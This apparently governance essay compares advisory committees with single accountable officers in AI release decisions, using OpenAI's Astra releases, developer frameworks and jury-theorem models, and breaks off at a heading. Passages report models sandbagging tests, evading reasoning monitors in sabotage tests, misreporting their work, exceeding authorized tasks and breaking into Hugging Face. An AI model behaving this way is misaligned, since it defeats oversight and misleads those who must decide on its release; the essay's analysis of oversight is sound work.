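# Advisory review committees and single accountable officers in AI release decisions

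## What is being compared

An AI release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when and on what terms to let people outside the company use a new model. The developer first tests the model, and someone then judges whether the results are good enough. Some companies divide that judgment between an advisory committee and an accountable officer. The advisory committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but cannot block the release. The accountable officer is the named person who then makes the decision and answers for it. An override is a decision by the officer that goes against the majority of the committee.

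It is unclear whether such a committee improves release decisions, since an officer who can ignore its advice might have made the same decision sooner without it. It is also unclear who bears the consequences if the officer overrides the committee and the model then causes harm. Both questions became practical in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a model that it rated at the top of its own scale for cyberattack capability, and it shelved the successor by the end of the month. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic worry that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely.

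### One release, step by step

The September model, GPT-6 Astra, is a usable example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the run-up to the launch, gives findings and dates but does not describe the company's internal review. The order of the steps therefore has to come from the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

Staff first run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that would suggest a dangerous capability, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. Astra's early results were worrying enough that OpenAI made them public before it had finished testing. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, widened its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security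 requirements. Later tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The Capabilities Report goes to the advisory committee, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group can determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected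 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the residual risk, meaning what remains after the company applies them. In one set of tests in which attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The committee reads the report and recommends release, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.

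Nobody has decided to release anything up to this point. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. If OpenAI followed its own rules, one person accepted that risk on the company's behalf.

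Finally, a committee of the board of directors can review the officer's decision, and the board can reverse it, whatever the advisory committee recommended. Astra was released on 3 September, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions.

The same sequence can end in a refusal. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Outsiders with no formal place in the sequence can also shape the result. OpenAI began releasing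 GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

### Four arrangements

A company could divide the power over a release between an officer and a group in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the group can do | Can the officer release against the majority? | Can the officer hold back against the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | There is no group | Does not arise | Does not arise |
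| Officer with an advisory committee | Recommend | Yes | Yes |
| Committee with a binding veto | Stop a release, but not order one | No | Yes |
| Committee that decides by vote | Release or hold back | No | No |

A binding veto lets its holder stop a release whatever the officer decides, but it cannot make an overcautious officer release a good model. The holder can be outside the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for regulation modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with technical testing and audits, under which the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". This would give an outside body both a veto and a reversal power. A board's reversal power can be added to any row of the table, so it does not distinguish the rows.

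With or without an advisory committee, a single officer makes the decision. The two arrangements therefore differ only in the benefits and drawbacks of non-binding advice. This difference is narrower than it may sound, because an officer without a committee still has the test reports and can question the people who wrote them. The committee adds a standing group with a duty to form a joint view and present it to the officer before the decision.

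Committee review could help. A member may see a route to harm that the officer has missed, or the group may ask for another test that turns something up. Under OpenAI's rules, employees can also request a summary of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an officer who means to override it knows that colleagues may find out. But review takes time, and both the officer and the members may examine the evidence less carefully, the officer because the committee has already been through it and the members because the decision is not theirs.

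An officer who always follows the committee's advice has in effect handed it the decision, as if the committee decided by vote, while an officer who is never swayed by the advice is deciding alone. Non-binding advice as such can help only when the officer falls between these extremes and changes their mind at roughly the right times.

Advice also cannot fix evidence that misleads both the advisers and the officer. A model might deliberately do badly on a test to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes an experiment in which the company told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions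 it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not mean that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. When sandbagging lowers a score, a committee helps only if one of its members distrusts the score and asks for a different kind of test.

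### Two kinds of error

A company makes a wrongful release when it releases a model it should have held back, and a wrongful delay when it holds back a model it should have released. What it should have done depends on the harm and benefit the model would actually bring in users' hands, regardless of how carefully it made the decision.

A wrongful release can do enormous harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, covers among other things the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Wrongful delay also does harm, though less dramatically. In late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports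 that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", which cost money whether or not they were wrongful. Extra safety checks also affect users. OpenAI conceded that Astra's can slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems against attack.

People who make these decisions talk about both errors together. Rai reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of the shelved model, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the delay, but also argued for slowing down.

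Since the errors differ in cost, counting them does not show which arrangement is better. Take some invented numbers. Out of 100 proposed releases, an officer alone makes 4 wrongful releases and 6 wrongful delays, which is 10 errors. With an advisory committee the same officer makes 2 wrongful releases and 12 wrongful delays, which is 14. On a plain count the committee has made things worse. Now let a wrongful delay cost 1 unit and a wrongful release cost *k* units:

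- officer alone: 4*k* + 6
- officer with an advisory committee: 2*k* + 12

The totals are equal when *k* is 3. If a wrongful release does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful delay, the committee is worth having despite the extra errors. When *k* is 10, the total is 46 units for the officer alone and 32 for the officer with a committee. When *k* is 1, the totals are 10 and 14, so the officer should decide alone.

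The same ratio applies to a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the company should hold the model back, and let a correct decision carry no loss. The expected loss is *p* × *k* from releasing the model and 1 − *p* from holding it back. Release is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9% at *k* = 10. A committee might vote for release because every member is 80% confident that the model is fine, but at *k* = 10 an officer who shares that estimate should still hold it back. An override therefore doesn't necessarily mean that somebody reasoned badly, because the officer and the members may agree on the facts and differ about *k*.

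A single fixed *k* simplifies the real losses. Most wrongful releases may do little harm and one may do more than all the rest combined, so an average over a short record can be badly misleading. Wrongful releases are also usually easier to detect than wrongful delays, because they cause visible harm. The public will never see what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done that October, so it cannot easily tell whether OpenAI was right to shelve it. The developer loses revenue from a delay, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company. An officer who is affected only by the company's losses will therefore use too small a *k*, unless someone holds the officer accountable for the harm to others.

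### Accountability and liability

To "answer for" a decision can mean to be accountable or to be liable for it. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is legal exposure to damages, fines or punishment for it. Suppose an officer overrides the committee and releases a model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The board holds the officer accountable by asking for an explanation and, finding it poor, dismissing the officer. The hospital sues, and a court finds the company liable and orders it to pay for the damage. The officer has lost a job but owes the hospital nothing. The company could also have to pay while the officer keeps the job, if the board thinks the decision was sensible on the evidence available at the time.

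OpenAI's documents assign release decisions and compliance to different parties. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Responsibility for compliance is narrower than liability for harm, and a company's internal allocation of duties does not bind a court considering whether an individual is liable. Knowing who decides on a release at OpenAI is therefore not enough to determine who would pay damages if it caused harm.

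### Accuracy, speed and who answers

Three tests determine whether an advisory committee is justified over an officer deciding alone. The first is accuracy, meaning whether decisions made with the committee lead to less total harm from error, with wrongful releases and wrongful delays each weighted by the harm they cause.

Speed is the time from test results to a decision. It differs from wrongful delay, which is a mistaken verdict, because a committee can reach the right verdict slowly, and the lost time still matters. Speed also matters when new evidence of danger requires a quick stop. Astra took 27 days from the first public warning to release. OpenAI ran further evaluations and strengthened its safeguards during those days, and its account does not separate the time the committee used from the time the engineers needed anyway. A long interval is therefore weak evidence that advisory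 review is slow.

The last test is whether an outsider can find out, after a release, who decided, what the committee recommended, and to whom the decider must explain an override. Astra's public record does poorly on this test. *Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout, and the system card's finding on Astra's cyber capability begins "we determined". OpenAI did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group when it introduced the group in its published rules, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter. The head of safety systems told the press why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and KTVU attributed the halt to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced, but neither detail establishes who made the decision. The rules point to the chief executive or a delegate, but an outsider cannot tell from them which of the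 two it was or whether the committee agreed.

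## Who decides on releases at AI developers

The one-page Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, determines who may release a model and who may only advise. Anthropic gives the decision to two executives, and other large developers give it to groups of executives or internal councils.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under the appendix, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints every member of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair is expected to rotate. Leadership therefore chooses its own advisers. This may help, since an officer is more likely to listen to advisers they respect. But leadership can also decline to reappoint a member who objects too often, and the appendix does not require it to give a reason.

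The group's remit covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework counts only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's effect on its users' mental health falls outside these categories, and OpenAI has a separate council of outside experts on well-being.

The group makes the final decision on some preliminary questions. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear, and a model outside the framework needs no review by the group. It only makes recommendations about the release itself, and OpenAI asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

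The appendix doesn't mention a vote, and it has no rule on quorum or on recording dissent. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". Suppose the group has seven members, five of whom want to hold a model back. If the chair sides with the other two, the group's official recommendation is to release. A chief executive who follows it has gone against most of the advisers, but is recorded as having taken the committee's advice. A chair can also recommend delay when a majority favors release. OpenAI may therefore never have a recorded "advisory majority", and anyone counting overrides would have to count the decisions that went against the chair.

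The appendix also lets leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation, whether or not the group has caused any delay. It states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", clearly in part to stop the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review. Under a separate fast track for emergencies, the SAG processes a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

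OpenAI's framework limits what the chief executive may decide. A model that reaches the High capability level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, the chief executive may release the model anyway only after concluding that they are sufficient. An override is therefore, at least formally, a disagreement about whether the safeguards meet the standard, and the standard is vague enough to leave plenty of room for disagreement.

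OpenAI's first version of the framework relied more on fixed limits. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI would score each model at one of four risk levels and deploy only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Leadership already made the decisions, and the board had a veto. The 2025 version dropped this ceiling. OpenAI explained that rerunning the capability tests on the protected model had been a bad way to measure safeguards, and that it was better to assess each safeguard directly. That technical argument is reasonable, but the change also made it more important who makes the judgment. Somebody had to assign the score too, but "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to interpretation than a score does.

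OpenAI promises to keep internal records of the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and of the group's decisions and reasoning. For major deployments, it also promises to publish its own reasoning for the release, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation or to disclose that leadership rejected it.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

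These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had issued its warning about Astra earlier that month, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI stated that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it reached one. It also committed to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards only up to the High level. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in a post that also linked to the 2025 announcement of the existing version and described the safeguards for the Critical level. It therefore seems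 not to have updated the framework before giving the rating.

The new version had probably not appeared by mid-November. At that time, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described the framework as a mix of automated evaluations and deeper expert assessments, which matches the 2025 text. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could have changed the rules on who decides without changing the tests. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 also refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

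OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by a board committee. Appendix B makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment that the framework covers, so on a strict reading "may" makes a required review optional. But the sentence covers decisions made during training as well as releases, so it could also mean that the group reviews only some training decisions and still reviews every release. Either way, the blog post does not repeal the framework. The sentence also doesn't identify who makes the determinations.

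Leadership would also approve any changes to the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as its other recommendations. The officer can therefore change the rules that constrain them, though the board can reverse the decision.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, has gained power over releases since its creation. OpenAI formed it in 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches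 and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI (2025) restated this authority in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

Appendix B, written two months after the Paris update, describes a more limited role for the SSC. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, but the board has the power to reverse them. Based on this text alone, the SSC would need the other directors' support to stop a release.

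State officials then obtained firmer commitments. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring plan. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published more specific terms the same day. They let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the risk falls within the company's own thresholds. This veto is binding, and the committee can use it without waiting for leadership to decide, as it would have to with a power to reverse decisions.

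The restructuring also left OpenAI with two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the models. Appendix B refers only to "the Board" because it predates the change. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across the organization, including the company. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to the committee. He is an AI safety researcher who worked on testing advanced models for the US government, and he will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

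A veto is useful only if its holder learns about the problem in time. Under the 2024 announcement, company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations before major releases, so the committee hears about a model from the people whose decision it is checking. The committee can ask for more information, but only if it knows what to ask for. Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to tell the SSC about overriding the SAG. Requiring this would take almost no effort, and it would alert the directors, who can stop a release, when the chief executive has overruled the advisers, who know the evidence but lack that power.

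### Anthropic's two officers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, and no standing committee reviews the evidence first. This process comes from version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024.

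If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both have to agree to a release, either can hold a model back, so the officer has something close to a veto. How freely the officer can use it depends on who the officer is. A founder with a large reputation can refuse the chief executive more easily than a manager whose career depends on the chief executive's goodwill, but a founder also has more to lose financially from a delay. With two deciders there is no majority to override, but it can still be unclear who answers for a release, because each can say that the other agreed, which an officer who decides alone cannot do.

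Anthropic informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding on a release. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust can elect company directors. The notice lets directors question the executives and replace them if necessary, but it does not stop the release.

An exception applies when a marginal-risk argument, that a release adds little danger because comparable models are already available elsewhere, plays a major role in the decision. The board and the trust must then both approve. The argument can be correct. If a rival has released a model that gives good instructions for an attack, a second model with the same ability may change little. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to release, and every developer can make it about the others, so that all of them lower their safeguards together. It makes more sense to require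 outside approval here than at other points because this is where executives are most tempted to deceive themselves.

OpenAI treats the same argument differently. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework does not require special board approval. OpenAI therefore relies on conditions and public disclosure, while Anthropic relies on approval by people outside management. Public disclosure lets outsiders object, though by then it may be too late. Approval by Anthropic's board and trust comes before the release, but its value depends on how independent their members are in practice.

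### Other developers

The February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework differ widely in design. The table also includes OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Developer | Who prepares or gives the advice | Who decides | Role of the board or a trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, through its chair | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse; its safety committee can halt a release |
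| Anthropic | No standing advisory committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Informed afterwards; both bodies must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | Not part of the release step |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not part of the release step |
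| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not part of the release step |

Google DeepMind's approach differs most from OpenAI's. Under the 2025 text, the company makes a dangerous model generally available only after an internal body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a given use. On paper, this body approves releases rather than advising on them. But its members are insiders, and the members of a council that formally approves releases can still all defer to the most senior executive.

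Microsoft's rule is closer to OpenAI's. Staff recommend deployment and argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the executive officers accept or reject the recommendation. Meta leaves the choice to a leadership team that can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. At both companies, more than one person makes the decision, which makes it harder to identify who must answer for it.

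Amazon's 2025 framework commits the company not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but this commitment does not specify who judges whether the company has met that condition. xAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers. A risk owner has a duty to reduce a risk but need not have any say over the release.

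None of these release arrangements focuses on telling the public about an override. OpenAI comes closest, with its internal record and its promise to publish the reasoning for major deployments, but an outsider would still have to infer the disagreement. Developers often revise these documents, so the 2025 texts are better evidence of the range of designs than of who now holds power at each company.

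### Should an ethics board's decisions bind?

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, examines how an AI developer could set up an ethics board to reduce the risks from its systems. It divides the design into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and covers whether the board's decisions should be binding under decision-making. The paper offers a set of options rather than a single recommended design.

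The case for giving an ethics board binding powers is strongest when its advice is most needed. A company can easily agree to another week of testing, but accepting an objection to the year's main product would be expensive. If the company can ignore such objections, the board may influence only decisions where little money is at stake. Binding powers also give outsiders evidence of the company's commitment before any dispute occurs, because the company has given up the ability to release a product against the board's objection, even when complying is expensive.

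One argument against letting an outside ethics board decide on releases is that its members may meet only a few times a year and know much less about a model than the people who built it. They may also be too cautious, because the board is likely to be blamed for a disaster it allowed but rarely for a useful product it delayed. Members may therefore set *k*, the relative cost of a wrongful release, too high, whereas an officer who counts only the company's losses sets it too low.

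Suppose everyone agrees there is a 10% chance that a model should be held back. If a wrongful release is *k* times as harmful as a wrongful delay, the model should be released only when that chance is below 1/(*k* + 1). An officer who sets *k* at 4 has a cutoff of 20% and wants to release the model, while a board that sets *k* at 19 has a cutoff of 5% and vetoes the release. The veto reduces expected harm if the true value of *k* is above 9 and increases it if the true value is below 9. Making the board's decision binding helps only if its bias does less harm than the officer's, and nobody can establish that from the board's design.

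Companies can also defeat a board's binding power by appointing agreeable members or describing a launch as a minor update that needs no approval. An advisory board has an advantage here. Because it can't do much with what it learns, companies have less reason to use these tactics and may show it more evidence and answer its questions more frankly.

A company can make some of a board's decisions binding and others advisory. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Its rulings on individual posts can be binding, while its recommendations about general policy are advisory. An AI developer could similarly let an ethics board block only releases above a stated capability level, or let it delay a release briefly so that the directors have time to look at the case. A short delay would limit the harm from an overcautious board but still force someone above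 the officer to pay attention.

### What the rules leave unknown

Published rules show who is allowed to decide on a release, but not whose opinion actually prevailed. If a company's records showed that its chief executive had never overridden the advisory committee, this could mean that the chief executive defers to the committee. It could equally mean that members find out informally what the chief executive will accept and write their recommendation to fit.

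*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press profile of Kolter, reported that he declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. A veto can affect decisions without being used, since leadership may withdraw a weak proposal rather than risk a refusal, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from knowing whether it does.

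A company may also break its own rules. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. No court has ruled on these claims, and they concern testing more than release. The attorney general also claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is right, even a state that can legally demand documents has so far learned little about how the company makes decisions.

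On 16 November, two months after Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organizations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on messages matters particularly for release decisions, because informal pressure on an advisory committee is more likely to appear in a chat than in a formal report.

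The subjects that assessors examine matter as much as their access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that developers start with at least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. An assessor could cover all three subjects without learning whether a chief executive had overruled the safety staff. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the SAG's recommendations, which OpenAI's policy already requires it to document, with what the company later released.

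## Models of how votes and one officer's judgment combine

A complete record of overrides would not show which were justified. To judge that, an outsider needs a standard for how an officer should combine their own judgment with the committee's votes. Probability theory provides one for a simplified decision, in which a model is either safe and the company should release it, or unsafe and the company should hold it back. Each person looks at the evidence, gives one of these two verdicts, and has a known chance of being right. Real committees argue, hedge and propose narrower releases, so the percentages below illustrate how votes and judgment interact and do not estimate how well any company decides.

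### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote between two options. Each has the same chance *c* of picking the right one, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the majority is right is then

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *h*) × *c*ʰ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ʰ

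where *h* is the number of members who are right, the sum runs over *h* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* people out of *n*. If *c* is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. If *c* is below one half, P falls toward zero.

When each committee member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three members, 83.7% with five and 87.4% with seven. Voting lowers accuracy when members are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 31.7% of the time.

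The theorem also needs members of equal skill. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. But the weaker members are still useful. If the two best decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time. An officer who is free to interpret the votes can therefore use information that a plain count misses.

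### An officer who weighs the votes

In a simple example, a committee has five members who are each right 70% of the time, and an officer is right 80% of the time. Safe and unsafe models are equally common, releasing an unsafe model is as bad as holding back a safe one, and each of the six people makes mistakes independently of the others.

The officer alone is right 80.0% of the time. In a committee of five, exactly three members are right in 30.9% of cases (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²), exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%. A majority vote is therefore right 83.7% of the time, more often than the officer, even though each member alone is right only 70% of the time.

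An officer who hears the committee's vote before deciding can be more accurate than either the committee or the officer alone. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the best rule for one decision-maker who pools the verdicts of several consultants. The officer can be counted as one of the consultants. A member who is right 70% of the time votes "safe" on 70% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. A "safe" vote from that member multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and an "unsafe" vote divides them by the same number. The verdict of an officer who is right 80% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

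Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Each member's vote gets a weight of ln 2.33 = 0.847, and the officer's verdict gets ln 4 = 1.386. These weights are log-odds. The officer adds the weights on the "safe" side, subtracts those on the "unsafe" side, and releases the model if the total is above zero. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin counts:

| Vote | Margin | Weight of the majority | Weight of the officer's verdict | What the officer should do after disagreeing with the majority |
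|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.847 | 1.386 | Override |
| 4–1 | 3 | 2.542 | 1.386 | Yield |
| 5–0 | 5 | 4.236 | 1.386 | Yield |

The committee splits 3–2 in 44.1% of cases. The officer decides these alone and is right in 80% of them, or 35.3% of all cases. When four or five members agree, the officer follows them, which gives the right decision in another 52.8% of all cases. This arrangement is therefore right in 88.1% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the binding vote and 80.0% for the officer alone.

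This officer overrides the committee in about one decision out of six, and 37% of those overrides are mistakes even though the officer weighs everything perfectly. The error rate is high because a 3–2 split tends to occur when the case is hard to call. A few overrides that turned out badly are therefore poor evidence that an officer should have followed the committee.

The more accurate the officer, the larger the majority needed to change the decision. An officer who is right more than 92.7% of the time should override a 4–1 vote, and one who is right more than 98.6% of the time should override all five members. At 70% or below, the officer should always follow the majority. With equal costs and independent errors, non-binding advice therefore beats a binding vote only if the officer is a better judge than the typical member. It is far from obvious that chief executives are better than their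 safety staff at judging whether a model is dangerous, even though they often have broader knowledge.

The number of advisers also matters. According to Nitzan and Paroush, the best-qualified person should decide alone whenever that person's weight exceeds the combined weight of everyone else. One adviser who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.847 and can never change this officer's mind, but two such advisers who agree have a combined weight of 1.695 and can.

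All this requires the officer to know how good each person is. *Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to pool votes using the members' voting records. That would work poorly for AI releases, because a developer makes only a few major ones a year and the records would be short. When skill is only partly known, following one expert may be the better choice. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under certain assumptions about how skill varies within a panel, following the expert is optimal far more often than following a simple majority, particularly in large panels. But the rule that is optimal more often is not necessarily more accurate on average, and the officer need not be the expert.

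### When the members share their evidence

Release committees fit the independence assumption poorly because their members read the same reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not solve this. Secrecy stops members from copying each other's votes, but misleading evidence can still lead all of them to the same mistake.

Suppose that on half of all occasions the five members rely on the same signal, such as a single test result, and that this signal is right 70% of the time. On those occasions they all vote the same way, so the committee is no more accurate than one member. Its overall accuracy is the average of 83.7% and 70%, or 76.8%, which makes the binding vote less accurate than the officer alone.

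Adding members to the committee helps little, because a committee of any size is right only 70% of the time on the shared occasions, so its overall accuracy can never exceed 85%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of the theorem, in which the evidence similarly limits the accuracy of even an enormous group.

Shared evidence can also mislead an officer who is free to ignore the committee. An officer who still weights the votes as if they were independent will defer to every 5–0 vote, even when the members all repeated one signal. That officer is right 79.1% of the time, slightly less often than with no committee.

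An officer who knows how often the members share a signal should override a 5–0 vote but yield to a 4–1 vote, which brings accuracy up to 82.5%. The committee is now unanimously right in 43.4% of all decisions and unanimously wrong in 15.1%, so the odds in favor of a unanimous verdict are only 2.9 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the officer's own verdict. A 4–1 vote can happen only when the members judged separately, and its odds are 12.7 to 1. In a more extreme example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which, so if all three agree, the group must be wrong.

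In practice, the officer could ask the members how they reached their views. An officer who could tell the shared occasions from the rest would be right 84.1% of the time. Members could also record a verdict before they discuss the case. Discussion gives each member more sources to draw on but also makes their judgments more alike, so the officer would want to see the votes from both before and after.

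These figures still assume that the officer's judgment is independent of the committee's. That assumption would fail if they all relied on a score the model had lowered by sandbagging.

### When a wrongful release costs more

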